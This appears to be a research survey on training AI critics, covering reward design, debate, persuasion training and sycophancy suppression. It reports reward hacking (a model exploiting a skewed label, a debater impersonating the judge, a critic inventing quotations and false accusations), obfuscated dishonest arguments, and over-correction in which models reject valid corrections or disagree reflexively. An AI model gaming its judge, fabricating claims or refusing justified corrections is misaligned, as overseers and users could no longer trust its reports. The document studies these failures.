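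Results were mixed for the two models that had already been through general post-training and got no further training on the tasks. One improved on five tasks and got worse on two, and the other improved on six and got worse on one. On novelty, one rose from 49.3 to 53.6 and the other fell from 49.7 to 47.5. The researchers also left fallacious arguments out of the training data because including them lowered scores on tasks whose arguments are mostly sound. A critic for real users would need to handle both sound and fallacious arguments. None of the seven tasks asks a model to write a reply, so the experiments show somewhat better analysis but don't show that the models write better critiques.

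In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) trained models to write replies. They asked whether the kind of reasoning that works on mathematics transfers to scientific argument. In four of their seven tasks, the model classifies claims, evidence or the stance of a reply. The other three involve writing, and the most relevant is to answer a reviewer's criticisms of a paper by conceding what is right and defending the rest. Existing models performed unevenly. OpenAI's o3, for example, classified 86% of evidence correctly, but correctly identified whether an author was agreeing with a reviewer, disagreeing or doing neither in only 49.5% of sentences.

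To train two small Llama models, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct answers to 3,000 examples and had it write a short justification for each. The Llama models learned to imitate the justifications and answers, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

*r* = (weighted sum of four scores) × gate.

The four scores cover whether the answer is correct, whether the reasoning is consistent with it, how much of the reasoning comes from the source text, and whether the format is right. For written answers, "correct" means sharing word sequences with a human answer. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks if the reasoning is too short or overlaps little with the source, so a model can't earn much from a correct answer alone. With no overlap, the gate is at most 0.5.

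After training, the larger Llama model's replies to reviewers scored 85.0 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the authors' real replies, up from 12.7 before training and compared with 84.3 for o3. The low starting score suggests that the untrained model often failed to produce a usable reply, so part of the gain may come from learning the task's format. In tests on the smaller model, imitation alone reached 85.5, and adding reinforcement learning lowered the score slightly to 84.9. Leaving the justifications out of the imitation stage made no difference. No human rated the replies, so these scores have the usual weakness of comparisons with a single reference text.

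The smaller model also learned to exploit at least one of the measures. In the evidence-detection task, 98% of examples have the same correct label. After full training, the model had an accuracy of 99.5% and an F1 score of 33.25, the scores a model would get by always giving that label. An answer key doesn't prevent this kind of reward hacking if one answer is nearly always right.

The source-overlap scores are a questionable choice for training models to contribute to an argument. They keep the reasoning grounded in the text, but they also reward repeating it. When the researchers retrained the smaller model without the score for drawing on the source, its replies to reviewers came closer to the human ones on all three measures of similarity.

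### Do the gains reach contested arguments?

Several of these projects also tested critics on text that has no answer key. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique, and 24% of the time found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic considered faulty, and a confident critique may have swayed them. The result is still some evidence that training on planted bugs helps critics with other kinds of text.

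Yu and colleagues had people compare revisions of 40 answers for each kind of task. People preferred revisions that followed the trained critic's advice to those that followed the untrained critic's by 22 to 9 in dialogue and 23 to 10 in summaries, with the rest tied. These are probably the best results for open-ended writing among the studies of revision. But against the critic trained on direct preferences, the same critic lost in dialogue by 14 to 17, although GPT-4 had rated it far ahead in the main test (87.0% against 68.7%). In mathematics and code, people preferred its revisions by 23 to 8 and 27 to 6. With only 40 answers, the 14 to 17 loss could be chance, but it doesn't support the large margin in GPT-4's ratings.

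Xi and colleagues tried Critique-RL on summaries of news articles, with a reward model in place of the answer key. The average score of the revised summaries rose from 19.9 with an untrained critic to 20.8 with a trained one. The critic also learned to predict the reward model's ratings, and its average error on a ten-point scale fell from 2.8 points to 1.0. However, the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, so it is unclear whether the critic learned what makes a good summary or only what that model scores highly.

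A reader can also check a summary against its source article, which makes even this task easier to judge than an argument about whether the city should abolish bus fares, where nobody can look up the answer. Critique-RL's first stage needs a verdict that can be looked up for every answer, so it can't be applied directly to such arguments.

Rewarding improvement does have one advantage over LMCA's ratings, because it can give credit to replies that don't object. Suppose a model suggests that free buses would also spend less time at each stop. If the author adds this to her next draft and it improves the draft, the suggestion earns a reward. A warning about full buses could also earn one by leading her to limit the proposal to routes with spare seats.

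However, a judge model may prefer a draft for its wording, as Huber and Niklaus's reviewers did. A critic could then receive as much reward for recommending smoother sentences as for finding a missing condition. Developers could reduce this problem by having the judge compare lists of the claims in each draft instead of the prose. They should also subtract the actor's gain from revising without a critique, which was large in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

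The most serious objections are the hardest to reward in this way. If the poorest districts have hardly any buses, the author should perhaps give up free fares and argue for new routes. An actor told to improve the case for free fares can't do that. It will probably add a sentence playing down the objection, and the critic will get little reward for finding the main weakness. Rewarding such objections would require letting the actor change the conclusion and having the judge assess whether the new one is better supported.

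LMCA's ratings could serve as the missing answer key. The critic would first learn to predict how experts rate other people's objections to a text, much as the trained Qwen judge does. It would then write its own critiques, while still earning part of its reward for predicting expert ratings correctly. The training texts should include some that experts have found no good objection to, so that the critic also practices leaving sound arguments alone.

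## What does training by debate teach?

A critic trained to win a judge's approval can be rewarded for an objection that sounds right but isn't, because no opponent answers it during training. Debate adds a second model to argue the other side, and the judge reads both arguments before deciding.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions that are too hard for a human judge to answer unaided. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so if one model hides a flaw in its answer, the other gains by exposing it. Developers can train a single model by having it debate itself, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves.

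The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which is warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to holidays, and they stop when one of them has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

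In principle, debate lets a judge settle questions far beyond her own abilities. Suppose a debater claims to have counted the prime numbers below a million. The judge can't recount them, but she can require a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. After about 20 steps, the dispute concerns a single number, which she can check. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle a very large class of problems this way.

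They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. A program that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the program preferred the true answer to every false one 88.9% of the time.

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Applied to critiques, this means that a true objection is easier to defend than a false one. Suppose one debater says that a hidden picture shows a cat and points to its green eye. An opponent who falsely claims that it shows a dog has to call the eye a blade of grass, and then needs another lie to explain why there is no green above or below it. But the judge has to notice that these explanations are strained, and Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

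Two rules of the game don't suit a discussion of free buses. A debater who changes its answer loses, so the first debater can't respond to Bali by proposing Hawaii. A debater can also win by refuting a single point of its opponent's. If an author accepts the warning about full buses and limits her proposal to routes with spare seats, she improves her argument but loses under these rules. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they want debaters to give their best answer at the start. The game may therefore teach a model to include the necessary qualifications in its first answer, but it gives the model no reason to accept one from somebody else.

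### When neither side can find the flaw

In the debate about primes, the opponent has to know which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that debaters often don't know where a mistake is. They had people debate physics questions before human judges and found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

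Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller numbers, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none. The debater picks some number X and says there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which without knowing where the factors are. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong, but that it doesn't know which.

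Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is much harder than following its proof. But they could build less obvious versions for every physics question they had studied. In these, the dishonest debater argues for a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion is false. After the debater has done this many times, some of the claims are almost certainly false, but nobody knows which.

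Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks five at random will find the error only 5% of the time. When the judge misses it, the argument looks like a sound one of the same length, and a debater who correctly objects that it contains a mistake will find that no easier to defend than if the argument were sound. Prover-estimator debate, a later variant of the game that AISI describes, is a theoretical attempt to solve this problem. There is little room for obfuscation in a four-sentence case for free buses, but there could be plenty in a long traffic forecast that supports it.

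### Persuasive debaters and persuasive advisers

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments, in which a program had marked the quotations that really came from the story. For comparison, some judges had a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

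| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. It made the judge less accurate when there was only a single adviser and nobody argued back.

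This method selected among finished arguments and did not train the models. Early attempts to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an improvement. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used much newer models and found, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that debate on code, logic and mathematics beat a single adviser only when the judge was capable enough.

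### Alice and Bob

Khan and colleagues measured whether debate helps the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns when the judge's verdicts are its reward. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on a judge model's scores. Their experiments used competition-style mathematics problems and a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which played two roles.

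1. Alice solves the problem and shows the working.
2. Bob reads the solution and comments on it, in at most 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. A smaller Gemini model, which stays the same throughout training, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is *r*, the share of the eight votes that favour Alice. Bob's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes go to Alice, for example, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results of debate training, not to train the debaters. They compared debate with training Alice without Bob and with training Alice directly on the correct answers.

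| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The larger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell. Alice learned to add remarks impersonating the judge or Bob, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. This helps a developer who has no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training.

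Some of the stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. But debate also helped in a second experiment, where the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. The judge stayed accurate longest when Alice could answer Bob's critique, and it stayed accurate longer with Bob's critique alone than with no critique.

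In that experiment, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and made false accusations in capital letters, and Alice replied with accusations of its own, also in capitals. So debate can improve the solutions while teaching the critic to make false claims.

Bob also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit worked, but it leaves a critic little space to explain a subtle mistake.

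### Why Bob stopped agreeing

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for Bob. One made Bob an "Honest Broker", who had to identify the decisive error if Alice was wrong and confirm the solution if Alice was right. The other told Bob to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest it was correct. Letting Bob support Alice matters because a debater told only to oppose has to object even to a sound answer.

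After training, Bob behaved the same way under both instructions, having often conceded early on but rarely later. Some of the late critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

The reward explains this, because Bob can never gain by strengthening the judge's confidence in Alice's solution, however good it is. Suppose Alice is right and the judge can see it. If Bob confirms the solution, all eight votes go to Alice and Bob gets 0, whereas quibbling and changing one vote gets Bob 0.125. The Honest Broker instructions allowed Bob to support the solution, but the reward gave Bob no credit for it. In the original proposal, by contrast, both debaters could defend the same answer and compete over who explained it better. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments,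 but the results were similar to training without Bob, or worse.

Bob's reward also levelled off early. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, Bob seemed to stop improving after about the first quarter of training, and Alice after about 40%. To find out whether Bob could do better, they kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, this time using the correct answers.

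| Experiment | What earns Bob a reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B-judge | Bob's own verdict on the solution is correct | Bob learned to classify solutions well |
| B-convince | The judge reaches the correct verdict after reading Bob's comment | Bob improved only slowly |

Both rewards encourage supporting a correct solution. B-judge shows that the model could learn to tell good solutions from bad ones, so that was not what held Bob back. B-convince suggests that Bob struggled to get the judge to accept the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its first impression. Explaining a verdict may also be harder than reaching one, as Saunders and colleagues found with summaries.

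For contested arguments, B-convince is the more attractive design because it would reward Bob for saying that a point is right and showing the judge why. But it requires a correct verdict to be specified in advance. Ordinary debate does not, though Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer.

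### Paying a critic only for improvement

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that a critic can earn a reward by copying a correct answer. Three generator models each answer a mathematics problem. Three critics then read the problem and all three answers, and each writes a new answer. Rewards come from an answer key rather than a judge, and the models in this "debate" don't try to persuade anyone.

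In reinforcement learning, the *advantage* of an answer determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. For a critic, it is

*A* = 2 × (*c* − *g*) + *l*,

where *c* is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, *g* is the share of generators that were correct, and *l* is a small adjustment that favours short answers. Leaving out *l*, the possible values are as follows.

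| Generators correct | Critic correct | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 of 3 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0 of 3 | +2 | 0 |

Because of the subtraction, a critic that copies its answer from three correct generators gets 0, rather than the 2 it would otherwise get for any correct answer. It gets the full 2 only when it solves a problem that all the generators got wrong. A critic that abandons a correct consensus for a wrong answer gets −2, so it isn't rewarded just for objecting.

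The subtraction affects the critic's incentives less than it appears to in the table. In every row, a correct answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, so the critic does best by being correct, as it would without the subtraction. Subtracting an amount the critic can't influence is a standard way to make reinforcement learning less noisy, and on average it doesn't change which answers the training favours.

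The results are consistent with a small effect. The trained team averaged 41.9% on five sets of problems, compared with 39.9% for an untrained team built on the same small model. When Pulici and colleagues trained the critics with the usual advantage instead, the team scored 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference could be chance. As further evidence, they note that their critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of problems, the highest rate of any model they tested. The rate was 18.5% for the untrained model and 19.3% for another model without this training.

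In mathematics, a critic that agrees with a correct answer has nothing left to add, but in a discussion of free buses it can agree and still have more to say. A reward could therefore discourage repetition by subtracting an amount that depends on what the critic writes. For instance, each sound point could earn 1 minus the share of earlier replies that already made it. With four earlier replies, a point made in all of them earns 0, a point made in only one earns 0.75, and a new point earns 1. The critic would then earn more by replacing a familiar point with a new one, provided that something else checks whether the new point is sound.

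### Rewards for persuasion

Other researchers reward a model simply for changing a listener's mind. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small models to argue for controversial claims against another model that starts out opposed. After each exchange, the listener rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim from 0 to 4, and these ratings are combined into

*S* = 0.5 + (agreement with the claim − agreement with its opposite) / 8.

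The persuader's main reward is the rise in *S* divided by the largest possible rise. If the listener partly disagrees with the claim (1) and partly agrees with its opposite (3), *S* is 0.25. If the listener then becomes neutral about both, *S* is 0.5 and the reward is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33.

Debating models often repeat themselves, as Lai's experiments showed, so Han and colleagues added a penalty for repetition. It applies when more than 10% of the eight-token sequences in a turn have appeared in the persuader's earlier turns, and it equals the excess multiplied by 0.1. A turn with 30% overlap therefore loses 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is small compared with a reward of 0.33. The penalty also doesn't apply when a persuader repeats an argument in new words.

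The penalty didn't stop repetition from rising late in ordinary training. Repetition stayed low when the persuader also received a list of objections the listener might hold. The objections seem to have given the persuader more to say. The full version added an estimate of how strongly the listener held each objection. In tests with one base model, it shifted listeners' agreement by an average of 17.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for ordinary training and 11.8 before training.

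The trained model made more concessions and looked for common ground more often than the untrained model, which resembles good discussion. But its instructions forbade it to change its position whatever the listener said, so its concessions were tactics. The reward would also be the same if the claim were false. Han and colleagues had people read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final opinion, and these inferences matched the listener's own report 78% of the time. This supports the measurement of persuasion but doesn't show whether the listener had good reason to change its mind.

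In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) trained a model called RebuttalAgent to answer reviewers' criticisms of scientific papers. The model first infers the reviewer's attitude and main concern, then chooses a strategy, and finally writes the reply. During reinforcement learning, an earlier version of the same model scores the reply for persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence. A separate score rewards replies that differ from a set of stock templates. This discourages vague answers that would fit any criticism, which a judge can still approve and a penalty for copied wording can miss.

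Three experienced reviewers rated replies to 100 review comments and gave RebuttalAgent an average of 9.57 out of 10, compared with 8.50 for the model it was built on. They rated attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, but not whether the original comment was right. He et al. also excluded comments that called for new experiments from the training data, to keep the model from learning to invent results. That was prudent, but it removed many of the cases in which the best reply is to admit that something is missing and investigate, so the model learns to defend a paper as it stands.

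### What a win is evidence of

A judge's preference for a model's case over the alternative is good evidence of the case's merit if a capable opponent has looked for flaws and the judge can check the disputed point, such as a quotation from a story or a step in a calculation. It is much weaker evidence if the judge never checks anything, or if the model that writes the reply also scores it.

Even a deserved win doesn't show how much a reply contributes. A debater needs only one objection that survives, and every other model may have raised the same one. An extension can't win, because it supports the argument it would have to defeat. If an author argues for free buses and a critic adds that they would spend less time at each stop, a judge who accepts the point will be more inclined to side with the author, so the critic loses under Bob's reward.

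The judge may also reach the right verdict and still get a poor picture of the subject. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true claims can win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. In their mathematical model, a debater can slant each report slightly without hurting its chances of winning, and the information it conveys this way can grow with every round.

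Suppose two models debate an author's argument for free fares, and the opponent attacks only the plan to pay for them with higher parking charges. The defender shows that the charges would raise enough money, and the judge correctly rules in its favour. Neither model has mentioned that the poorest districts have hardly any buses, so the author doesn't learn the main weakness in her argument even though it won.

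## Does rewarding disagreement make a model contrarian?

Most of the training methods described so far reward a model for finding fault and give it little or nothing for leaving a sound argument alone. Whether that makes a model contrarian depends largely on how heavily false objections are penalized and how many of the training texts are flawed.

### When objecting pays

Suppose a true objection earns a reward *b*, a false one costs *c*, and making no objection earns 0. If the model's best objection has a probability *p* of being true, objecting earns on average

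*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which is more than 0 whenever *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). With *b* at 1 and *c* at 3, the threshold is 0.75, so the model should keep quiet about an objection that is only 70% likely to be right. With *c* at 0, the threshold is 0, and the model should raise any objection that has the slightest chance.

A developer who used LMCA's overall scores as a reward would be setting *c* to 0, since even the worst possible critique would get at least as much reward as no critique. She could raise the threshold by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. If she subtracts 0.3, a critique gets a positive reward only if experts would score it above 0.3.

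She could also reward restraint. Bob's reward in the debate experiments did not, even when Bob's instructions allowed support. If she gives a reward of *d* for silence whenever the objection would have been false, the threshold becomes (*c* + *d*) / (*b* + *c* + *d*). With *b* and *d* both at 1 and no penalty (*c* = 0), the threshold is 0.5.

The mix of training texts matters because a model that can't tell good arguments from bad ones can still learn which verdict is usually right. If 90% of the texts are flawed, a model that always objects is right 90% of the time, but it would be wrong 70% of the time on a set where 70% of the texts are sound.

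A penalty for false objections doesn't remove this problem. With *b* at 1 and *c* at 3, always objecting still earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 per text on the first set. A perfect critic earns 0.9, so learning to tell flawed texts from sound ones adds only 0.3. If 75% of the texts were flawed, always objecting would earn nothing and a perfect critic would earn 0.75. The incentive to tell the texts apart is greatest when the share of flawed texts equals the threshold, because always objecting and never objecting both earn nothing at that point.

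A capable model is unlikely to object to everything, but the rate of flawed texts it learned in training can be wrong in use. Suppose a feature is twice as common in flawed texts as in sound ones. Where 90% of texts are flawed, the feature raises the odds of a flaw from 9:1 to 18:1, or about 95%. Where 30% are flawed, it raises them from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46%. If the model should object only when the probability of a flaw is at least 75%, it should object in the first case but not in the second.

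CriticGPT tended to invent more flaws as it caught more real ones, which fits this arithmetic, but it mostly reviewed code. For other subjects, the closest evidence comes from attempts to suppress sycophancy.

### Resisting errors and refusing corrections

Training or prompting against sycophancy can lead a model to reject valid input from users, which researchers call *over-correction*. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for it with 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. They added the hint "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure" to each question and counted how often the model accepted the hint.

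They compared several treatments of three small models. One was fine-tuning on invented examples in which the model disagrees with a mistaken user. Another was their own method, SMART, which trains a model on its own reasoning. SMART explores many lines of reasoning for each question, branching more where the model is uncertain, and rewards each step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer. For example, if two answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A step that makes the correct answer 90% likely lowers the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so its reward is about 0.53 before some rescaling. A correct final answer adds a reward of 1.

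The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 56.7% of the questions in the first column's test when the user made no suggestion.

| Treatment | Correct despite a wrong suggestion | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | not reported |
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 37.0% | 50.2% |
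| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Across the three models, the versions fine-tuned to disagree accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of valid corrections, and the versions trained with SMART accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. Judging a method requires looking at how often the model accepts both valid corrections and wrong suggestions. With the step-by-step prompt, the model accepted most of both, so it was largely deferring.

The table gives no figure for the untreated models, so it can't show how many valid corrections the models stopped accepting because of fine-tuning. The hint is also only a tentative, correct assertion with no reason given. A model that keeps its wrong answer may have disregarded the hint, or it may have rechecked its answer and repeated the mistake.

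In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by measuring four small models before and after training and by distinguishing pressure from evidence. When a model answered correctly, the user proposed a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?". When it answered incorrectly, it received a note with relevant evidence, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. The researchers then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. Some pairs taught a model to keep a correct answer under pressure, and others taught it to change a wrong answer when given evidence. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on Llama 3.1 8B in a fact-checking task.

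| Training examples | Gives way to pressure | Accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Accepting evidence only | +4.2 | −12.5 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 |

Training only on resistance prevented more good changes of mind than bad ones in this model. Training on both kinds of example kept most of the resistance without making the model worse at using evidence. However, both abilities improved in only nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B rarely gave in before training, but it gave in more often on all four datasets after training meant to prevent this. Developers therefore can't assume that the right mix of examples is enough and have to test the trained model.

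Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim about the answer, attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The claim was false for the half of the questions that the model had answered correctly and true for the half it had answered incorrectly. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% vs. 78% of the time), but it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer less often (27% vs. 98%).

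On a benchmark that measured only deference to users, Opus 5 would look far better. Since half of the claims were false, 98% isn't an ideal score either, though a model should usually favor a good textbook over its own first guess. Some of the difference may come from how confident each model was, so Shapira and colleagues also varied the instructions given to a single model. Prompts that warned only about deferring to the user also made models adopt fewer claims from trustworthy sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the leading models).

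They suggest that models treat what a user says as evidence and give it too much weight. They found that a false claim had about the same effect whether the model expected the user to see its answer or only an independent grader. If the model agreed just to please the user, it should have agreed less when it expected only the grader to see its answer. On this account, a developer who wants less sycophancy has to teach a model to weigh evidence better, because making it less responsive in general reduces justified changes of answer as well as unjustified ones.

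### Turning agreement down from inside

Researchers can also reduce sycophancy without retraining by *steering*, or adjusting a model's internal activations while it writes. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, checked what else this adjustment changes. For each of 25 topics, a user stated one position and, in a separate conversation, the opposite one. Llama 3 8B agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but usually rejected the reverse. A test with only the pro-book position would have counted this stable preference as sycophancy.

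Buchan took the difference between the model's average activations when it disagreed and when it agreed, and added this to the activations during new conversations. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. Agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell; the paper gives the drop as 20% in one place and 14% in another. The loss was larger with a neutral prompt, where even half the steering strength reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

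Vennemeyer and colleagues reduced sycophantic agreement while leaving agreement with true claims largely unchanged. Their result may differ from Buchan's because they computed a steering direction specifically for sycophantic agreement, while Buchan's direction contrasts all agreement with all disagreement. Both results come from a few models and simple claims, so it is too early to say how reliably developers can separate sycophantic agreement from agreement with true claims.

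*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an adjustable setting that can increase or decrease sycophancy, partly because of the risk of over-correction. The method identifies the activation patterns that vary most between sycophantic and independent answers. It then scales that part of the model's activity by the square of the setting, and the rest by the setting itself. Across three models and three datasets, the best settings reduced sycophantic answers by an average of 15.4 percentage points.

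Their main results don't show whether a high setting makes a model reject valid opinions. For example, one test used stories told by people who were in the wrong but claimed to be innocent. Raising the setting increased one model's share of independent verdicts from 57.9% to 87.0%, but a model that blamed every narrator would score 100%. The test would need an equal number of innocent narrators to show whether the model had become more discerning.

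### Instructions and room to think

Users can try to prevent sycophancy themselves by asking for it in the prompt. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. They asked each question with a remark leaning towards yes and again with one leaning towards no, and calculated

*S* = log₁₀(share of "yes" when the remark leans to yes / share of "yes" when it leans to no).

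If a model answers yes to 60% of the questions in the first case and 30% in the second, *S* is log₁₀(2), or 0.30. A score of 0 means the remark made no difference overall, and a negative score means the model's answers tended to shift away from the user's view. The measure doesn't require an answer key, so it suits arguments like the one about free buses.

Bhalla and Gligorić found that adding the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" helped some models and backfired with others. A Llama model agreed with the user more, while Claude Haiku 4.5 over-corrected and disagreed more. They also list Claude Opus 4.6 among the models that over-corrected, but report that it was still slightly sycophantic with the instruction, so Haiku is the clearer case of over-correction.

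Haiku leaned against the user even without the instruction. When the user's remarks expressed certainty, its average score was −0.35, so it said yes less than half as often when she favored yes as when she favored no. This is perhaps the most direct measurement of contrarianism in a widely used model, but the wording may explain part of it. Some remarks were questions like "Isn't it certainly not A?", where a one-word "yes" can mean agreement that the answer is not A. Haiku's most extreme score, −0.97, came from questions that expressed certainty.

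A longer prompt with ten examples worked better. In each example, the model identifies what the user assumes, considers what it would answer under the opposite assumption, reasons from general knowledge, and then decides. For Claude Opus, *S* fell from 1.40 to 0.02 on remarks that expressed certainty. Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence for or against a claim, so at least that model wasn't simply ignoring the user. Haiku's scores remained negative, and Bhalla and Gligorić conclude that the prompt over-corrects models that already resist the user.

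Models may also abandon an answer or stick to it when challenged because they have no space to reconsider. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had four small models answer multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much the model could write before giving its final answer.

| Qwen3-4B | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
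| Correct answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | −1.3 | +5.7 |

With more space, the model abandoned somewhat more correct answers but corrected far more wrong ones. If *a* is the share of answers that were correct at first, *k* the share of those that the model abandons, and *r* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, the change in accuracy is

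(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *k*.

Being challenged raises accuracy when the initial accuracy *a* is below *r* / (*r* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so being challenged helped. A model with the same two rates that was initially right 90% of the time would have lost about eight points.

When Qwen3-4B had to answer immediately, steering reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy stayed the same. Activations that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped predict whether it would abandon a right one when replies were short, but with long replies they did not improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence. Lee concludes that correcting wrong answers and abandoning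 right ones become distinct behaviours once a model has room to reason.

That is encouraging, but Lee didn't test whether steering becomes selective with 1,024-token replies. The models also gave their first answers without any reasoning, so the long replies were their first chance to work through the problem. Some of the improvement might have appeared even if the user had only said "Think it over". The results at least suggest being wary of sycophancy tests that require an immediate answer.

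### What users complain about

Since mid-2026, users have complained that chatbots object too much, though few of the complaints come with measurements. *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (Horn, 2026), a user's account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, describes constant caveats and small disagreements that have little to do with whether the claim is true. Horn's example is a reply from Claude Opus 5.5 that calls the literal claim wrong but a weaker version plausible. Such a reply is a useful qualification only if it specifies where the literal claim fails.

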